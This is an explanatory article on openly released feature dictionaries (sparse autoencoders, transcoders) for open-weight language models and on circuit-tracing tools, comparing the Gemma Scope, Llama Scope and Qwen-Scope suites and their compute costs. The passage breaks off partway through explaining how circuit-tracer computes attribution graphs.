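# Openly released feature dictionaries and circuit-tracing tools as shared research infrastructure

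## What feature dictionaries and attribution graphs are, and where their costs fall

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output by examining the numbers it computes on the way. Some of its methods need little more than the model itself, but others need long and expensive preparation. Before a researcher can ask which concepts a language model used to answer a question, somebody has to train auxiliary networks that re-express the model's internal numbers in readable units. Since 2024, companies, universities and non-profits have done this work for a number of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download) and have released feature dictionaries, which list the readable units, and software that draws attribution graphs, which show how those units combined to produce a particular output.

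### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 26. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes information within one position (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Both parts add their output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token, either in the residual stream or as the output of attention or the MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for every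 token that could come next.

Trying to interpret a model through single neurons, each one number inside an MLP, mostly fails. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also gives, is superposition. The model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. This is possible because a space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can use the extra ones with little confusion as long as few concepts are present at once. Neurons are also often non-zero, as *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it is hard to tell when one is actively responding to anything.

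### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions and few are present at a time, one can try to learn the directions from data. This technique, called sparse dictionary learning, is older than language models. Olshausen and Field introduced it to model biological neurons as the sparse factors underlying natural images. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) is a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024. It credits two earlier papers, by Bricken and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, with showing that a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could extract interpretable features from transformers, the architecture of today's language models.

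An SAE rewrites an activation $x$, with $n$ entries, as a sum of a few features. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the report on Google DeepMind's first large release of SAEs, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The encoder's output $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, nearly all of them zero. $M is much larger than $n$, often 32 times larger or more, according to Hanna and colleagues. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ gives how strongly that feature is active. Some papers, including *Gemma Scope*, call the learned direction a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept that it may or may not match.

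Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small over billions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is $\lambda$ times the number of active features. Earlier SAEs penalized the sum of the activation strengths (an L1 penalty), which encourages sparsity but also shrinks those strengths. The function $\sigma$ also makes the activations sparser. In the JumpReLU version, it sets to zero anything below a threshold learned separately for each feature, and in the TopK version, it keeps only the $K$ largest entries.

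A toy case shows the trade. Take an activation with four entries, $x = (3.1,\ 4.6,\ 2.0,\ 0.6)$, and a dictionary of sixteen features with all offsets at zero. Suppose the encoder returns thirteen zeros and three positive numbers: 5 for a feature that one might label "names of cities", 2 for "French text" and 1 for "start of a question". The decoder then adds up

$$5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2\,(0, 0, 1, 0) + 1\,(0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3.0,\ 4.6,\ 2.0,\ 0.8).$$

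The squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the three active features add a penalty of 0.3, so the loss is 0.35. Leaving out "French text" would lower the penalty by 0.1 but add 4 to the error. Adding a fourth feature to remove the remaining 0.05 of error would increase the penalty by 0.1, so the SAE leaves that small error unexplained.

This loss has no term for meaning. Researchers have found that many of the resulting directions are readable, but they have to check each feature, usually by looking at the text that activates it most and the output tokens it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, show a feature that responds to Michael Jordan but more strongly to the word "synergy".

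To learn whether a feature matters to the output, a researcher performs an intervention, which means changing the feature while the model runs and observing the effect. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, recommend adding to $x$ only the difference that the edit makes, $x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$, where $f'$ is the edited version of $f(x)$. Switching off "names of cities" in the toy case gives $(0.1,\ 0.6,\ 2.0,\ 0.6)$. The residue is unchanged, so the SAE's own inaccuracy cannot cause a change in the model's answer. The answer could still change because the edit pushed the model into a state that it never reaches by itself.

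### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE reads an activation and reconstructs the same activation. It describes what the model represents at one place and leaves open how an MLP computed it. A transcoder has the same form but a different target: it reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output through a few active features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes further. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for layer $\ell$ is a sum over all the layers up to it,

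$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. The attraction is that a concept which several successive layers keep re-computing can appear as one feature instead of several copies. "Feature dictionary" covers SAEs and transcoders of both sorts, and a suite is a set of dictionaries for many layers and places of one model or model family.

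An attribution graph uses transcoders to show how a model arrived at one predicted token on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active on the prompt, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Its edges give the direct effect of one node on another. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph for Gemma 2 2B contains features for Texas that lead to features promoting the word Austin, and shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who describe this case in a joint account by researchers from five organisations, regard such graphs as hypotheses to test with interventions. They also note that each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how the model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds in general. In many cases, error nodes take up so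 much of the graph that they hide the important paths. Even when Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a varied set of test prompts. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they show what information attention moved to a position but not why.

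### What has to be paid once, and what each study pays

Studying a model with a given method has a fixed cost, which somebody must pay once before anyone can start, and a marginal cost for each experiment after that. The fixed cost of feature dictionaries has three main parts.

To train feature dictionaries, researchers first collect activations by running the model over billions of tokens. They either save the activations at every location that will have a dictionary or regenerate them for each training run. Saving them takes a lot of disk space (Lieberum and colleagues estimate about 100 tebibytes for one location in a nine-billion-parameter model), but they calculate that this is still usually far cheaper than running the model again.

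Training the dictionaries is the larger engineering problem. The work grows with the number of places in the model where dictionaries are trained. For multi-layer dictionaries it grows faster, because every layer needs a decoder for every later layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) state in *Gemma Scope 2* that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation unless the code skips inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one training run for a cross-layer transcoder would take roughly 210 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, for Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for the 9B model, with more features and more training text in the second case. A group that has to search for good settings would need several such runs.

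Someone then has to label the features, since a direction without a description is of little use to most people. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, say that labelling millions of features by hand is infeasible. Their pipeline shows a language model 40 short passages on which a feature is active and asks for a description, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. Checking the descriptions costs more: $588 per 100,000 features to have a model identify, from the description alone, which passages activate the feature, and $18,700 per 100,000 for the older method of simulating the activation token by token, both with the same open-weight model. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object to the cost of gathering such evidence in bulk and instead train a model once to describe features from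 their directions, which replaces much of the repeated labelling.

Some of the labelling work recurs with each study, though. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable, and they labelled the features in their graphs by hand. Researchers who need accurate labels for thirty features will probably re-examine all thirty, whatever labels came with the dictionary.

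Each additional study still requires running prompts through the model and the dictionary, computing graphs, performing interventions and thinking about the results. The machine time needed to compute a graph is proportional to the number of features active on the prompt, so longer prompts take more time.

If $F$ is the fixed cost, $N$ the number of studies that use the result and $m$ the marginal cost of a study, the average cost per study is

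$$\frac{F}{N} + m.$$

Suppose $F$ is the 210 hours for the Gemma 2 2B transcoder and each study uses 2 hours on the same chip. A single study then takes 212 hours, while ten studies average 23 hours each and a hundred average 4.1. Ameisen and colleagues likewise describe the up-front compute for a CLT as "amortized over its application to circuit discovery". A set of transcoders can be reused across studies. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the Qwen-3 transcoders of Hanna and colleagues instead of training new ones. If the transcoders are published, $N$ can also include other people's studies.

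For someone who downloads a dictionary, $F$ is zero and only $m$ remains. But $m$ includes running the model, which a released dictionary doesn't make any easier, and a small group may not have the resources to run a large model. Remote execution addresses this by letting researchers send experiment code to a model that runs on someone else's hardware. $N$ counts only the studies that the dictionary can serve, so a researcher who needs a dictionary for another model, or for another place in the same model, faces a new $F$.

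Probes and steering vectors require a set of examples for each new concept, but no trained dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains on activations from labelled examples to detect one chosen concept, such as whether a statement is honest. A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to an activation to push the output one way. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the average activation on examples without a property from the average on examples with it. Both Gemma Scope teams contrast the expense of SAEs with that of these methods. However, probes and steering vectors require the researcher to know beforehand what to look for, while SAEs can surface concepts that nobody specified.

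The comparison therefore depends on the number of questions, $N$. If a probe costs $p$ per question, including examples, and $p$ is greater than $m$, then training a dictionary costs less on average once $N$ exceeds $F/(p - m)$. With $F = 210$, $m = 2$ and $p = 5$, that happens after 70 questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't calculate a threshold, but they similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known and using an SAE when a reusable vocabulary will serve many questions. A public release removes $F$ for the user, who then compares only $m$ with $p$. The dictionary can then cost less even for a single question, including one that a probe would have answered better.

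### The positions in dispute

The case for the releases is that they let more people do this research. Lieberum and colleagues argue that the cost of training a full suite of feature dictionaries had limited research outside industry, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents the release of its tracing method as a way to let anyone build on the work.

The opposing view is that researchers still need their own compute. Two training runs on the same model can produce different dictionaries, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even when the learned directions are fairly stable, the activations assigned to them often vary. Checking for this requires a second dictionary, which someone has to train if the publisher hasn't supplied one.

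The releases may also narrow the choice of models that researchers study. The circuit-tracer library at first supported two models, with one and two billion parameters, and later added a third with four billion. If researchers choose models that already have feature dictionaries, they may come to treat a few small models as representative of language models in general.

The last position is that the releases entrench a disputed method. On this pessimistic view, free dictionaries keep people working with SAEs after the evidence has turned against them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and found them "not competitive" with simple baselines for either steering outputs or detecting concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that SAEs come close to a fine-tuning reference in steering on the same benchmark once a supervised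 procedure selects and labels the features. This is a partial defence, and it reintroduces the need for labelled examples.

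## Paying the training cost once: Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

Until mid-2024, the largest feature dictionaries described models that outsiders could not run. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists Anthropic's dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, and OpenAI's for one late layer of GPT-4, with up to 16 million. Researchers elsewhere usually trained dictionaries only for small open-weight models or for a single layer of a larger one.

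A dictionary for layer 12 shows which features are active there. To find out where those features came from and what they lead to, a researcher also needs dictionaries for the layers before and after, and for the attention and MLP outputs in between. Lieberum and colleagues therefore argue that circuit analysis on larger models needs a comprehensive suite of dictionaries. Training a suite multiplies the compute needed for one dictionary by the number of places in the model that the suite covers.

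He and colleagues also hope that open dictionaries will serve as a "common language" for interpretability researchers. If every group trains its own dictionary, one group's feature 4,012 has no counterpart that another group can look up. Groups that use the same dictionary can check each other's claims about the same feature.

The case for the suites is that outside researchers had the questions and often the skill, and lacked only the resources to train the dictionaries, which one organisation could do once for everybody. Using the dictionaries then takes little effort. In the notes that accompany the Gemma Scope 2 files for one model, McDougall and colleagues show how to load a dictionary with a single function call, and they recommend a size and a sparsity level that suit most tasks. The strength of the case depends on how much the training cost and what it produced.

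### Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in July 2024, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). Each layer has SAEs at three places: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. Each place has two SAEs, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B model. These 408 SAEs make up most of the "more than 400" in the main release. The rest include SAEs with a million features at three layers of each model, a few SAEs for the 27B model and the chat-tuned 9B model, and transcoders for the 2B model. Lieberum and colleagues count over 30 million features in total, though they expect many to overlap.

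They published several sizes because a larger dictionary isn't always better. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower features in a large one, and researchers disagree about whether the narrower ones are more useful. Llama Scope describes a feature in one of its larger dictionaries that responds only to Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller dictionaries responds to historical movements in general. The Brexit feature would suit a study of British politics, but the broader feature might be more useful for studying how a model represents political change. Lieberum and colleagues also trained each dictionary at several levels of sparsity, because researchers have no agreed measure of which level is best. Counting these variants, Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 SAEs.

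They report that the whole suite took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In DeepMind's announcement of the release, Lieberum and colleagues give a different comparison: about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The two figures can be checked against each other. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, puts that model's training at $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and estimates training compute in general as 6 operations per parameter per token. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model family, the 9B model trained on 8 trillion tokens. So

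$$0.20 \times 3.14 \times 10^{23} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{22},$$

$$0.15 \times (6 \times 9 \times 10^{9} \times 8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{22}.$$

The figures agree to within a few percent, which is closer than we should expect from such rounded numbers. The 15% excludes the compute Google spent on a larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B was trained to imitate. Including it would make the suite's share smaller.

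#### Why DeepMind stored the activations

The saved activations for Gemma Scope took up about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model one more time.

A rough count of operations shows why regenerating activations takes so much computation. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or about 18 billion per token for the 9B model. An SAE with 131,000 features for this model has about 0.94 billion parameters, and training it takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, or 5.6 billion per token. For a dictionary near the end of the model, producing the activations therefore takes about three times as much computation as learning from them. For a dictionary in the middle, it takes about half that, because the model can stop at that layer. A single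 full forward pass also produces the activations at every place in the model, so a team that saves them can use that pass to train hundreds of dictionaries.

Saving also let Lieberum and colleagues vary the sparsity setting separately from the other settings and retrain a dictionary whenever they liked. They say regenerating would be better for a team that is short of disk space, cannot read its disks quickly, or knows in advance exactly which settings it will use.

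Reading the data from disk fast enough was also difficult. An SAE is a very shallow network, so each training step is short and the next batch is needed almost immediately. Training one SAE on the 9B model without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second. Several SAEs for the same place in the model, with different sparsity settings, would each have needed the same data at that speed.

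Lieberum and colleagues solved this by putting servers between the disks and the training jobs. For each place in the model, several servers each read their own slice of the saved activations and hold a limited number of batches in memory. All the training jobs for that place request batches from the same servers, so one read from disk serves many jobs. The servers continually replace the oldest batches with new ones. A job that falls behind, for instance after a crash, uses its record of what it has already processed to get the missing batches when the servers next go through the data. The jobs therefore don't all receive the same data in the same order, which Lieberum and colleagues considered a minor drawback given the speed.

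#### One dictionary and the whole suite

Lieberum and colleagues report the speed of one typical training run but not its length. A batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,000-feature SAE takes 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. The rest is arithmetic. SAEs of this size trained on 8 billion tokens, so

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{4096} \approx 1.95 \text{ million batches}, \qquad 1.95 \times 10^{6} \times 0.045\ \text{s} \approx 88{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 24.4\ \text{hours}.$$

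Training one dictionary takes about a day on eight chips, or 195 chip-hours. Many university groups could afford that, even with some failed attempts, if they had the activations and could read them quickly enough.

The 9B model has 126 places where a dictionary can be trained (three in each of 42 layers). Training one dictionary of this size for every place would take the same eight chips about 128 days. With five sparsity levels per place, roughly the average in the release, it would take 21 months. A million-feature dictionary has eight times as many features and was trained on twice as much text, so each one takes about sixteen days. The whole suite took $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, equal to about 1,400 of the one-day runs, or nearly four years on the eight chips.

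The releasers' argument is therefore strong for research that needs many layers but weak for research that needs only one. Downloading a dictionary saves a group studying layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B a day of machine time and the work of setting up the training. A group that wants to follow a computation through all 42 layers probably could not have afforded to train the dictionaries itself.

### Gemma Scope 2

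DeepMind's second release, in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues say that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, around five times as much as the first, and trained over a trillion parameters. They believe the release is the largest of open interpretability tools by an AI lab. They don't say how much compute it used.

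Every layer of every model has SAEs at the same three places as before, and now also a transcoder, in sizes of about 16,000 and 256,000 features. Four layers of each model have a wider choice, up to a million features for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues added a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its predicted output in half of the transcoders, so the features don't have to account for the part of the MLP's computation that a single matrix can describe, and the predictions improve. For one combination of size and sparsity in the four-layer sets, the release also includes dictionaries trained from different random seeds, so users can test whether a finding holds in another dictionary without training one themselves.

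For chat-tuned models, the first Gemma Scope had SAEs for only three layers of one model, which Lieberum and colleagues trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat markers. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for the chat-tuned model at every size. McDougall and colleagues took prompts from two public collections, had the chat models answer them, and continued training the existing dictionaries on the resulting activations. Starting from a trained dictionary shortens training and makes the two versions easier to compare, because many features keep the same position in the dictionary.

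#### Why dictionaries that span layers cost so much more

The cost of the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in Gemma Scope 2 comes from the number of decoders they need. A model with $L$ layers needs $L$ decoders if each layer has its own transcoder. In a CLT, the features read at layer 1 need a decoder for each of the $L$ layers, the features read at layer 2 need $L-1$ decoders, and so on down to a single decoder at the last layer:

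$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a CLT needs 351 decoders where separate transcoders need 26. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953. Each decoder would also be larger, because the larger model's activation vectors are longer. If the number of features per layer stays the same, parameters and computation both grow with the square of the number of layers.

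McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation with sparse kernels, routines that skip features whose activation is zero. An ordinary matrix multiplication processes every feature, although only 50 or 150 out of several hundred thousand may be active. Each active feature writes to at most $L$ layers, so with sparse kernels the work for a fixed number of active features grows roughly in proportion to $L$ instead of $L^2$.

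Sparse kernels don't save memory, because a feature that is inactive on one token may be active on the next, so its weights have to be kept. McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights across many chips. They avoided the more common arrangement, in which each chip holds a full copy of the network and processes different data, because the copies would have to exchange very large updates after every step.

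McDougall and colleagues also saved training time by building the multi-layer dictionaries from the single-layer ones they already had. Matryoshka training had made the first features in each single-layer dictionary work as a small dictionary by themselves, so the researchers could take just the beginning of each list. Joining these beginnings produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often have a feature for much the same concept. The researchers therefore went through the layers in order, and whenever they chose a feature, they crossed off the features in later layers that matched it most closely. The combined dictionary started with far more active features than they wanted, and they reduced the number gradually over 50,000 training steps. In the example for which they show the training, the features moved away from their starting directions but remained fairly similar to them,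 so much of what the combined dictionary learned evidently came from the single-layer ones.

Even with these savings, McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models, probably because the number of decoders grows as models get deeper and takes up too much memory. For every model size, they also trained a less demanding alternative, a crosscoder, on four layers of the residual stream. Each crosscoder feature reads from one of the four layers and helps reconstruct that layer and any later ones among the four, so the crosscoder needs ten decoders regardless of the model's depth.

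McDougall and colleagues compared attribution graphs made with a CLT and with single-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 1B. The CLT's graph needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on the output. Researchers studying the 4B, 12B or 27B model can still draw graphs with the single-layer transcoders, but these will probably be larger and harder to read than a CLT's would be.

### Llama Scope

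Zhengfu He and colleagues at Fudan University and two Shanghai research institutes released Llama Scope in October 2024, a few months after the first Gemma Scope. It covers one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Each layer has SAEs at the same three places DeepMind chose and a transcoder for the MLP. Each SAE and transcoder comes in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, for a total of 256 dictionaries. At that time DeepMind offered transcoders only for its 2B model, so Llama Scope was the more useful of the two for studying the MLPs of a larger model.

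The group did not have DeepMind's storage. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation at one place in the model takes up about 8,000. So He and colleagues produced the activations during training and discarded them after use. The language model fills a buffer in memory, and the dictionary trains on activations drawn from it in random order. When half have been used, the language model refills the buffer and the program shuffles it again. Shuffling helps because activations from the same document resemble each other, and the dictionary learns less from a batch of similar ones.

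When several chips are used, each holds a complete copy of the language model and part of the dictionary. Producing activations is slow but takes relatively little memory, so each chip does it independently. The dictionary and the data needed to update it take a lot of memory, but its training steps are fast. He and colleagues say that with this method, a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, is enough to train a dictionary on a model of this size.

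He and colleagues estimate that saving the activations first would have required about 2 terabytes of disk space and a reading speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. The disk estimate looks low for a project like DeepMind's. At 8,000 bytes per token, 2 terabytes hold about 250 million tokens, and 8 billion tokens would need around 65 terabytes for each place in the model. The storage saving is therefore probably larger than they claim.

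In exchange, they had to produce the same activations again for each size of dictionary, which was tolerable because they trained few variants. Their SAEs keep a fixed number of features active, usually 50, so they could set the sparsity directly instead of training at several penalty settings to find a good one. (After training they replaced the fixed number with a threshold, so that a complicated token can have more than 50 active features and a simple one fewer.) DeepMind wanted about five levels of sparsity at every place and would have had to regenerate the activations many more times. The two teams' opposite decisions are therefore both consistent with what Lieberum and colleagues say about when to regenerate.

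He and colleagues don't report how long a run took or what the suite cost in total. They do report how well their dictionaries work beyond the training data, which affects how many studies can use them. They trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, and reconstruction error was 12% higher near the end of documents eight times as long. They also applied the residual stream dictionaries to the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. Someone studying the chat model can probably start with the existing dictionaries, at least if a general measure of reconstruction is good enough for their purpose.

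Llama Scope and Gemma Scope were also trained on different text. Llama Scope used SlimPajama, a public dataset, whereas Gemma Scope used text from the same proprietary sources as the Gemma models. Another group with enough chips could therefore, in principle, retrain Llama Scope from scratch, but nobody outside Google could do the same for Gemma Scope.

### Qwen-Scope

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the team that builds the models also made their dictionaries. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models. Each group contains one SAE for every layer of its model, all at the same size and sparsity level. The seven models have 272 layers in total, so the release contains 544 SAEs.

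Five of the models are dense, with 1.7 billion to 27 billion parameters. The other two, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network to process each token. None of the other three suites includes a mixture-of-experts model, although many of the strongest open-weight models now use this design.

The size of an SAE depends on the length of the activation and the number of features. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B has activations of 2,048 numbers, the same as Qwen3-1.7B, so a dictionary of 32,000 features has the same number of parameters for both. Training SAEs for the larger model still takes more computation, because the model itself takes more computation to run and has 48 layers instead of 28. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the Qwen Team also trained dictionaries with 128,000 features, 64 times the length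 of the activation, to capture finer distinctions.

Qwen-Scope covers less of each layer than the other suites. Its SAEs are all trained on the residual stream, with none for attention or MLP outputs, and it has no transcoders. Users can see which features are present after each layer and can strengthen or suppress them, but they cannot draw attribution graphs that depend on transcoders. This fits the Qwen Team's aim of using features to steer, evaluate and further train its models. Six of the seven sets of dictionaries are for base models, which have not been tuned for chat, and the exception is the set for Qwen3.5-27B.

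*Qwen-Scope* gives less detail about training than the other papers. The training text came from Alibaba's own pretraining data, and the description of the training doesn't include the number of tokens or the compute. The Qwen Team also removed extremely large activations, which appear most often at the first token of a text and can dominate the reconstruction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an outside test of released dictionaries, points out that the Qwen Team doesn't specify the cutoff. Anyone who wants to evaluate these SAEs under the same conditions has to guess which activations to leave out.

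### The four suites compared

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | October 2024 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Publisher | Google DeepMind | Fudan University and partners | Google DeepMind | Alibaba's Qwen Team |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B |
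| SAEs | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream only |
| Transcoders | 2B only | All layers | All layers; CLTs for 270M and 1B | None |
| Features per SAE | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 or 128,000 | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Trained on a chat model | Three layers of 9B | None | All sizes | 27B only |
| Training text | Proprietary, 4 to 16 billion tokens | Public (SlimPajama) | Proprietary; chat prompts from public sets | Proprietary |
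| Activations | Stored, about 20 pebibytes | Regenerated during training | Stored, about 110 petabytes | Not reported |
| Total compute | Over 20% of GPT-3's training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

All four suites plausibly save outsiders an expense they could not afford, since each covers every layer of at least one model with several billion parameters. But only the first Gemma Scope comes with a total for compute, so users can only guess at the saving from the others by counting dictionaries and parameters.

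The quality of the released dictionaries is easier to establish, because anyone can test them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers 44 released SAEs from both Gemma Scopes, Llama Scope and an older OpenAI release for GPT-2, plus six from Qwen-Scope. One of the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries, at layer 6 of the 2B model, left 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained with about 38 features active. Sparser and denser versions are available for the same layer, and one with about 76 active features left 19% unexplained. Because DeepMind published so many variants, a user who finds 23% too high can download the denser dictionary instead of training one.

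### Other releases, and what users have done with them

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another suite, by a different team at Alibaba, for chat-tuned Qwen3 models that Qwen-Scope does not cover. It covers all three places in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, and the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8B model. The team trained it on 14 Nvidia H20 chips with about 9 billion tokens of public text. When the paper came out in June 2026, the team had not released the weights but promised them "in the coming months".

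The dictionaries released so far for Gemma 4, Google's next generation of open-weight models, come from individuals. Google's documentation for Gemma Scope presents the Gemma 3 suite as the current version. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a dictionary of 131,000 features for the residual stream at layer 30 of the 31B model. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* announces SAEs for all 60 layers of the same model, with 43,008 features each. Kruger published his on a personal website without peer review, and labelled 50 features per layer, about one in 860. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, covers a model of 70 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest in the four suites. Goodfire had built these SAEs for its own commercial product. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries feature by feature, also lists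 releases by OpenAI and the non-profits EleutherAI and Apollo Research.

Other groups also train and publish dictionaries, including for quite large models. But none of these releases covers several places in every layer, at several dictionary sizes, for a model with tens of billions of parameters, as Gemma Scope 2 does. Judging by the arithmetic for the first Gemma Scope, this is probably because of the compute required. A capable individual can train one dictionary per layer, but each additional place, size and sparsity level multiplies the compute needed.

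The best evidence that outsiders benefit is research that needs many suites. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines whether the features in transcoders differ from the model's own neurons, using eleven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Its transcoders include those of Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, Hanna's Qwen3 transcoders, and CLTs that another researcher had trained for two small models. Without these releases, the authors would have had to train transcoders for every model, and they would probably have studied only two or three. They still trained some transcoders themselves, and released those too.

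## Tracing circuits with little or no hardware: circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher who has downloaded a set of transcoders still has to find out which features influenced the answer, draw a readable diagram of their connections, and test the explanation by changing the features. Hanna and colleagues noted in 2025 that many researchers used feature dictionaries but few assembled the features into circuits, which they attributed to the technical difficulty. Several libraries could train dictionaries, but only one could find circuits, and its users first had to build a dataset of prompts and choose a measure of the model's performance. Open-source tools had not gone beyond models of 2 billion parameters.

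The released suites spared these researchers from training their own feature dictionaries, but each study still took substantial resources. Two tools, circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia, are meant to reduce that burden. Circuit-tracer is a free library that computes attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia runs it on its own machines for anyone with a web browser. Anthropic announced the library and the web version on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version. A user supplies one prompt and gets back a graph, which takes a few lines of code with the library and none on the website.

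### How circuit-tracer computes a graph

The program pairs a model with its transcoders. It runs the prompt through the model once and records which transcoder features are active at each layer and token. It then treats the output of each MLP as the sum of those features, plus whatever the transcoder did not reconstruct.

During this run, the program also records the attention patterns and the normalization factors. The attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier position, and the normalization factors are the numbers by which the model rescales its activations before each layer. Normally, strengthening one feature could redirect attention, or it could enlarge the activation so that normalization shrinks every other feature's contribution. The program prevents this by freezing the patterns and factors at their recorded values. Only additions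 and multiplications by fixed numbers then remain between one feature and the next, so the effects are linear.

For per-layer transcoders, the input that a feature $t$ receives, before the encoder applies its threshold, is therefore

$$h_t = c_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, e_t.$$

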